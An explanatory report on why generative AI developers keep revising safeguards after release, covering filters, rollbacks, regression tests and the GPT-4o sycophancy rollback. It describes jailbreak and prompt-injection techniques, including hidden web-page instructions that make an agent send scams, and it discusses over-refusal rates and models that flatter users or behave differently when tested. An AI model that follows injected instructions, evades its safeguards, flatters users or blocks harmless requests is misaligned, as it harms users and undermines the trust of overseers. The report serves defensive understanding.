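# Why Generative AI Developers Must Keep Updating Safety Measures: Changing Law, New Threats and Public Expectations

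## Why safety duties continue after a model is released

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots are its most familiar form. The companies that build this software test it before release, but they continue the safety work for as long as people use it. They retrain their models, tighten filters, close accounts and sometimes withdraw a product. This work continues because laws change, people find new ways to attack or misuse the software, and the public comes to expect more of it. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so a weakness that affects one conversation in a million still affects many people.

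### Models, developers and deployers

Every generative AI product is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. In pre-training, the developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of examples and people's ratings of its answers. The developer then combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, web search or a content filter, to make an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, for example, while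 ChatGPT is a system. A company can therefore change a product considerably without changing the model's weights.

A developer is a company that builds a model or system and makes it available (EU law uses the word "provider"). A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model or system in its own work or service, such as a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on a model from Google. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and laws often define the category by the amount of computation used in training.

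Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few developers supply a very large number of deployers. Bengio and colleagues count this dependence among the main difficulties in managing AI risk, since one flaw can spread to hospitals, banks and schools at the same time. Deployers see how people actually use the product, but usually only the developer can repair the underlying model, and it may not learn of a problem unless a deployer reports it.

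### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of unsafe output or action. Developers apply safeguards at several layers, and the deepest is training. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and use red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find weaknesses that further training can correct. But removing data works less well against narrow habits, such as offensive language, than against whole fields of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. And because people tend to like agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them.

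A lighter tool is a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before every conversation. For example, a bank can tell its chatbot not to give investment advice. Either company can rewrite its own instructions in minutes, but the model may not follow them reliably. Filters sit outside the model and screen what users type and what the model produces. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

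Developers can also monitor accounts, looking at users' behaviour rather than at single answers, and close those that show signs of malicious use. A patient user may still escape notice by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Finally, developers can limit who has access to a model and what the model itself can access. A developer might open a new model to registered users first and to everyone later, a step that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists among the measures in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Limits on the model matter most for AI agents, which plan and act through tools such as a browser. An agent's mistakes do less damage if it cannot post online or edit files.

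None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers stack them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice lies in front of solid cheese in the next. The comparison assumes that the holes fall in different places, but separately built AI models can share weaknesses, and a trick that fools the main model may also fool an AI filter. Extra layers also increase over-refusal, where a safeguard that is too broad rejects harmless requests. Developers have to judge how strict to make each layer, and the right answer can change as the product and its users change.

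### One approval or a continuing duty

A single approval works well for a product that stays the same. An inspector who tests an electric kettle learns something about every kettle of that design. The finding still holds three years later because the kettle has gained no new functions and hardly anyone has tried to defeat its safeguards.

The risks of a generative model can change after release. Its abilities can grow because the developer can train it further, give it more computing power for each answer, or connect it to new tools. Its uses spread as deployers put it into settings that the original testers never considered. Attackers also learn new ways to write jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as web pages or emails that divert the model from its user's task. Developers generally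 need examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so defences tend to lag behind new attacks.

Tests before release would leave a good deal unknown even if nothing changed afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that most of these tests are run in controlled conditions and that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their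 scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models.

That experiment supports monitoring models after release, but it is also a reason for caution about updates, since a change that users like can make a product less safe without affecting the usual scores. A continuing duty therefore has to include testing the changes themselves. At workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, Rao and colleagues heard a related complaint that organisations buying AI products struggle to check each new feature against their own policies before it goes live. Their report also cites a warning that technical standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

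Monitoring a released model takes staff and computing power and can mean reading private conversations, and each repair may disrupt deployers who built their services around the old behaviour. These drawbacks are reasons to choose carefully what to monitor and how often. They do not justify approving a model only once, because a single approval is enough only if the product and its surroundings stay the same. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug, because trials are too small to reveal the rare ones. AI law has borrowed the term post-market monitoring for this practice of systematically collecting and reviewing evidence about a product's safety after it goes on sale.

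### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer can do after release depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some companies let customers adapt a hosted model without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. A few developers of open-weight models also publish their training data and code.

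A developer who finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it centrally for every user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists further options: returning to an earlier version, withdrawing the model, checking who the customers are and watching for misuse. None of these measures works reliably on downloaded copies. Anyone who runs a copy can switch off the filters that came with it and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over 3 million times a month from a single site.

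The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a repaired version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the repair helps only where the companies and individuals using the model adopt it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself develops open-weight models. The framework concludes that developers should set stricter triggers in the tests they run before an open release, because there will be no central controls to limit the risk later.

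Most of the safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to happen early. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing later harmful retraining as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A developer can also offer hosted access for a trial period and publish the weights only after seeing how people use the model.

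Openness also has advantages. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, outside researchers can examine the model directly, and local developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power that misuse through retraining is mainly a concern with well-resourced groups. Central control also carries a risk, because a bad update to a hosted model reaches everyone as fast as a good one. Still, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Rules that depend on recalling or patching a model will therefore fail to cover open-weight models with abilities that hosted models had only a short time before.

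### Three pressures and four kinds of obligation

A hypothetical example shows how the pressures arise together. Suppose a developer releases a homework chatbot in January. The chatbot answers only from its training, and a filter checks what pupils type. A tutoring firm builds the chatbot into its lessons. In July, the developer adds web browsing.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot for school pupils in January and adds web browsing in February. Anyone who can publish a web page can now put text in front of the model, including hidden instructions to recommend a scam. The January filter does not screen web pages because the chatbot could not read them then. The risk assessment describes a product without browsing, so the developer must redo it if the law requires an up-to-date assessment. A new law on children's chatbots may also have taken effect since January. Parents put up with out-of-date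 answers before, but they expect a chatbot with web access to keep children away from dangerous sites, as a school's web filter would. The developer could screen pages before the model reads them, limit pupils to approved sites and monitor the logs for problems. If the model were open-weight, someone else could have added browsing without telling anyone.

What a developer is required to do depends on the form the pressure takes. A statute binds every company within its scope, and a regulator can enforce it with fines or orders. But major legislation takes years, while AI abilities improve month by month. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the European think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) write that very specific rules go out of date before they apply, while very vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU AI Act deals with this partly by requiring "state-of-the-art"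 measures, so the duty changes as the technology does. A filter that satisfies the requirement this year may fall short next year, even though the text of the law is the same.

A court decides whether a company must pay for harm only after someone has been harmed and sues. There is no list of required safeguards, and the decision can depend heavily on what the company knew. If the homework developer had received reports of hidden instructions and left browsing switched on, it would be in a worse position than a company facing a danger nobody had foreseen. How far existing law reaches is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built the application, the deployer or the user.

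A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The most detailed are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A company can usually rewrite its own framework, and Soder and Prović observe that most voluntary schemes rely on public pressure for enforcement. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier commitments that found companies had kept some commitments much better than others. A few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of these voluntary practices compulsory.

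Commercial pressure on developers does not depend on legislatures or courts. Customers cancel, deployers write safety conditions into contracts, and bad publicity puts off new buyers. In the example, the tutoring firm could ask for new test results before it renews, and would probably get them sooner than a regulator would. But a developer who delays a feature for testing may also lose customers to a rival who does not. The pressure is weakest when the injured person is not a customer and has no subscription to cancel, such as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image.

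People in that position have to rely on lawmakers to act on public opinion. Soder and Prović cite surveys in which 71% of people worldwide favoured regulating AI and 82% of US voters said that technology executives could not regulate themselves. However, 63% of the US voters also thought that government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of new technologies.

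## How developers change safeguards after release

The developer of a hosted model follows much the same routine whether a regulator, a court or unhappy customers demand a change. After someone notices a problem, staff judge how serious it is, choose a fix, test it and release it in stages. If the fix makes things worse, they restore the old version. They also record what they changed. The routine can take a few days for an urgent fault, or months if the company has to build a new kind of filter.

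### Detection and triage

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian law and the EU's code for general-purpose models. The framework lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, warnings from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. After a security incident in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

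These channels tend to find different faults. Automated monitoring works best on misuse the company already knows how to recognise. Users notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as a change in the model's tone. But few users will spend 30 hours trying to break a filter, so some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic ran one for the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). British and American government testers and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

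Outside researchers can do more with access to a company's own systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Staff then have to decide which reports are urgent. OpenAI's procedure has staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and alert the right teams, who look for the cause and work out how many people it affects. Suppose a parent complains that the homework chatbot from the earlier example recommended a scam. The fix can wait for the next update if the model misunderstood one question, but the case is urgent if a web page contained hidden instructions, because every pupil who opens that page is at risk.

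Anthropic used a numerical threshold to judge the seriousness of attacks in its bounty programme. Each attack had to extract answers to eight set questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This threshold distinguishes an attack that happens to work on a few questions from a method that would help someone through a whole project.

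### Kinds of fix

Closing an account takes minutes once staff have decided that a user is malicious. This stops the user only until they open another account, and other people can still exploit the same weakness. An automated monitor may also mistake a security researcher for a criminal, and a small company that wrongly loses its account may lose its product.

Changing the model's standing instructions is about as fast. The new wording applies to every conversation, so it can make the model overcautious on unrelated subjects or conflict with a deployer's own instructions.

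Filters vary more in how quickly they can be changed. Most filters score each request or answer and block it if the score is above a threshold. Staff can move that threshold quickly, but a new filter needs examples, training and testing, which can take weeks or months. Filters don't change the model's weights, so they are less likely than retraining to change the answers that get through. Their main risk is blocking harmless requests or answers. Running them can also take a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first version of Anthropic's filters increased the computing needed by 23%.

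Developers also have to decide what happens after a filter triggers. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban, some users believed it had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) explains in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the weights were the same, but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Paddo adds that in Anthropic's attack tests on the next version, every successful attack worked on the fallback model. Passing requests to a second model avoids refusing them outright, but the developer then has to defend both models.

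A developer can switch off a feature for everyone very quickly, but reopening it to trusted users takes longer because staff have to check who they are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable is for all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets useful research continue, but an independent researcher may struggle to qualify, and anyone who steals an approved account gets the version with looser safeguards.

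Retraining usually takes weeks. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 Instant model in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. Retraining can remove unwanted behaviour that a filter would only hide, but all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so retraining to change one behaviour can alter others.

The last option is to withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version. For a hosted model this can take about a day. Going back removes the fault along with everything else that was new, so faults the update had repaired may return. A complete withdrawal leaves deployers without a working product until they find a replacement.

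Developers often use a quick fix while they work on a slower one. The homework developer could switch off browsing the same afternoon, add a filter for web pages some weeks later, and, in the next round of training, teach the model to ignore hidden instructions.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

Developers need to test whether a fix solves the problem and whether it causes new ones. They usually begin with stored sets of questions, which they can run in bulk without involving users. Experts then try the new version by hand. Developers can also test a filter in a shadow deployment, in which it scores real requests but does not yet block any. This shows how many people the filter would have interrupted.

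Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage from problems that testing missed. In an A/B test, a small group of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the results. A larger release may begin with selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview in June and promised general access later. Before the preview, staff spent several weeks attacking the system and strengthening its safeguards. Staged release works only if the company measures the right things during the early stages and is willing to stop the release.

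### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 passed through all these stages and still failed. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

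In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the sycophancy in its April update to training. The company refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

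OpenAI's update did well on the stored tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update in an A/B test also liked it, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

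OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

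OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B test results were good. The company would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI admitted it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

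Some of these changes appear in later releases. In 2025, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. By August 2026, it was publishing emotional reliance scores with an ordinary ChatGPT update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update, lists tests that include simulated conversations about mental health and checks for whether the models deceive users.

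### Over-refusal and the accuracy of filters

The GPT-4o update made a model too agreeable, but a fix can also make a product refuse too much. This happens easily with filters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would therefore be harmless, even though the filter classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly.

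A stricter threshold might catch 4 more of the harmful requests but double the number of wrongful blocks, adding another 5,000. That would not be justified for a filter against swearing, but it might be for one against instructions for making a nerve agent.

Better filters can reduce both kinds of error. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Further testing showed that attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful question through innocent text, or by having the model answer in a code that could not be understood from the answer alone. The new system that Cunningham and colleagues describe therefore examines the question and answer together.

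The system works in two steps to save computing power. First, a check that uses very little of it reads signals from inside the model while it writes, and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI filter for a closer look. The first check can be oversensitive because it does not refuse anything by itself.

Anthropic measured this system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in December 2025. The first check sent about 5.5% of requests for a closer look, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would refuse 500 requests in a million, of which at most 500 would be wrongful refusals because some of the requests may really be harmful. The first version's published rate of 0.38% would have meant 3,800 refusals. In the paper's own comparison, however, the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the new design may account for a much smaller part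 of the improvement. The saving in computing is clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but thinner. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but the difference could partly be luck. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The tests covered only questions about weapons, and a shadow deployment cannot show how many harmful requests a filter misses.

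An average rate of over-refusal also doesn't show which users are most affected. A filter for biological weapons may interrupt a biologist every day while rarely interrupting someone planning a holiday. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

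Anthropic was more cautious about cybersecurity the next month. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, even though the filters would block some harmless work. The filters still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, paddo puts the loss at 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

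### Regression tests and safety records

If each update can change a model in unexpected ways, the safety evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. A company that updates its model every month might never have complete evidence for the version people are using. It could update less often, but known faults would go unfixed for longer.

Developers answer this objection partly through regression testing. They run the same tests on the old and new versions and look for anything that has become worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to ChatGPT, compares the scores of successive versions. The table below gives the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules in four of the tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases and switched off its outer filters, so failures are much more common in these tests than in ordinary use.

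| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

The small drop on violent wrongdoing between June and August could be chance, but OpenAI found real declines in the other three tests. For sexual content, it relied on another safeguard outside the model. The decline on self-harm is more worrying because the share of the model's messages that failed rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the update anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

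In April 2025, OpenAI also let good results from users outweigh a warning. In 2026, however, the warning came from a formal test, and OpenAI published it and checked the live trial for harmful responses as well as popular ones. A live trial may still miss a rare failure that appears only in a long conversation, so the decision depended heavily on the monitoring that followed.

Regression tests can find only the problems they measure. Even a perfect comparison of old and new scores would have missed the April 2025 fault, because there was no test for sycophancy. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI warns readers that they should generally not compare its latest scores with those in older reports. It partly addresses this by including earlier models in each new table, but a regulator would have trouble following one risk over two years from the published figures.

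Repeating every test after every small change would be very slow, so developers also need rules for when to reassess a model. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Further training, a new use or a serious incident may require a fresh assessment, and the company can run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. For its most capable models, it also checks every six months whether the report it keeps under EU rules needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. New models arrive so often that this exception could apply regularly, although the new model would need its own report.

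The public record is growing quickly. OpenAI published a report on its GPT-6 update on 7 October 2026, and its *Safety* page lists another for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and includes a change log. These reports help outsiders see what a company tested, but the company chooses most of the tests and decides how to describe the results.

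Regulators do not always learn whether a fix worked. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to safety improvements across the industry. It recommends that the law require developers to write a plan for fixing each failure, and that someone later check that they carried it out.

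## How new attacks weaken existing safeguards

A fix that works when it is released may stop working later, even if the developer changes nothing. The developer has to choose a defence first, and attackers can then study how the product responds and adjust their attacks until one gets through.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Many safety tests use a fixed list of attacks collected from past incidents, research papers or competitions. The developer runs the list against the model and calculates the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguard. A fixed list is easy to rerun, so it suits regression testing. But developers can train a model on the listed attacks, or on similar ones, and then the score improves more than the protection does. Suppose the homework developer collects 500 web pages with hidden instructions and its new filter blocks 498 of them. The developer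 still doesn't know whether the filter would stop a scammer who found their page blocked and wrote a different one.

In an adaptive test, the testers know about the defence and can change their approach after each failure. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the twelve published defences they tested this way failed. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these companies, which depend on such defences, know about the problem.

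Longer lists of known attacks help only up to a point, because they cover only what had worked by the time people compiled them. Bengio and colleagues describe a project in which the public contributed over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They found in early 2026 that attack success rates had been falling but were still relatively high.

Adaptive testing takes skilled people days or weeks, and the result depends on how good they are. If they fail to break a safeguard, it may be strong, or they may have missed a weakness that a better team would have found. Developers therefore still need fixed tests, which reliably show whether an old weakness has come back.

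### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can also succeed simply by trying often enough. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

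If each attempt to bypass a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer improves the safeguard so that each attempt has only a 0.01% chance, the attacker's overall chance drops to about 10%. However, it returns to about 63% if the attacker makes 10,000 attempts, ten times as many as before.

Layered safeguards are appealing because each layer can stop attempts that get past the others. If one layer stops 99% of attempts and a second stops 99% of the rest, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. More will get through if the layers share weaknesses.

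Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose one approach in 1,000 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but someone who picks an approach at random and repeats it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 250 attempts, the chance of success within 1,000 attempts is about 98%. Once an attacker publishes a method that works, the next person may need only one attempt.

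Developers can reduce the number of attempts an attacker makes as well as the chance that each attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and monitoring leads the developer to close the account after 50 attempts, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. The attacker could continue from new accounts, but opening them takes time and leaves more evidence.

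Some requests are riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each request its own probability of producing a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one harmful answer across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few unusually risky requests can account for most of that chance. A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while people send deployed models billions a day, so the test probably misses the riskiest ones.

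Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from a small test. For each test request, they estimate the probability p of an unsafe answer, even if the model answered safely, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they extend the line to forecast the risk among many more requests. In experiments on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. When they forecast the risk of the single riskiest request, they underestimated it about a third of the time.

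A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate that rough could still help a developer anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and the simulated attackers in the experiments did not adapt. It therefore accounts for the scale of use better than for new kinds of attack.

### Prompt injection once models can act

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when chatbots mostly wrote text. Hidden instructions in a document might spoil a summary, but a person still had to act on it. A model that can browse, send messages or change files may carry out the instructions itself. For example, if the tutoring firm lets the homework chatbot email parents, hidden instructions on a web page could cause it to send them a scam message from the firm's address.

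*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the article in December 2025. SQL injection is an old weakness in which a database treats something a visitor typed into a website as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, whether that came from the developer, the user or a stranger's web page.

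Developers can mark outside text as untrusted and train models to give it less weight, which David C agrees makes attacks harder. He is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fully solve prompt injection. He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and that safer designs became normal only after years of data leaks. Generative AI could follow the same course if companies build it into most of their software before they deal with the risk.

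Figures from late 2025 support his concern. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) found that prompt injections were succeeding less often, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success. That rate might be tolerable in a chatbot that only summarises articles, but it is far too high for an agent that can make payments.

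By August 2026, criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). A test result from 2024 may therefore understate the danger, because more people are trying to misuse the product and it can now do more.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote joint guidance on AI agents, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published in July 2026 as *Careful adoption of agentic AI*. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is needed at all before giving it to an agent. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found in December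 2025 that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets.

### How hard the best safeguards are to defeat

The institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its staff act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. By the end of 2025, they had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested.

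However, the effort needed to defeat safeguards had changed a great deal. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. This was partly because the first system had a weakness that was already public, while the second required the expert to find a new one. The institute expects a beginner would take far longer. It also cautions that it measured how often a model complies, not whether the answers are accurate or whether a beginner could use them.

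Other safeguards have improved much less. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking takes about 5 hours of work for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that quotes only its result for biology may therefore mislead people about the whole product. Davies also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

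More capable models are not automatically safer. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks and found almost no relationship. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the money and effort that companies put into them. A developer therefore can't expect an old safeguard to improve just because it installs a better model. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if the filter that monitors it has not been updated to match.

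The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard are also an unstable measure of its strength, because attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks and that the technique worked even against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI, one of the organisations that attacked Anthropic's filters, measures the cost in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for every field tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than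 $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000.

The comparison is useful because every model faced the same attacks, but those attacks combined known techniques. FAR.AI held some techniques back and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", so the $14,000 figure is closer to the price of one kind of search than to the price of defeating the model.

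Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure for safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that companies use shared tests and publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each way of offering a model, since customers with special access may get weaker safeguards than the public.

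Public measurement may also become harder. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Government testers could still examine a model after its release, but by then attackers would have access to it too.

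### Criminal and state misuse in 2026

Developers' threat reports supplement laboratory tests of possible attacks with cases of actual misuse. OpenAI has published such reports for more than two years. In August 2026, it closed the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure in victims*. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams.

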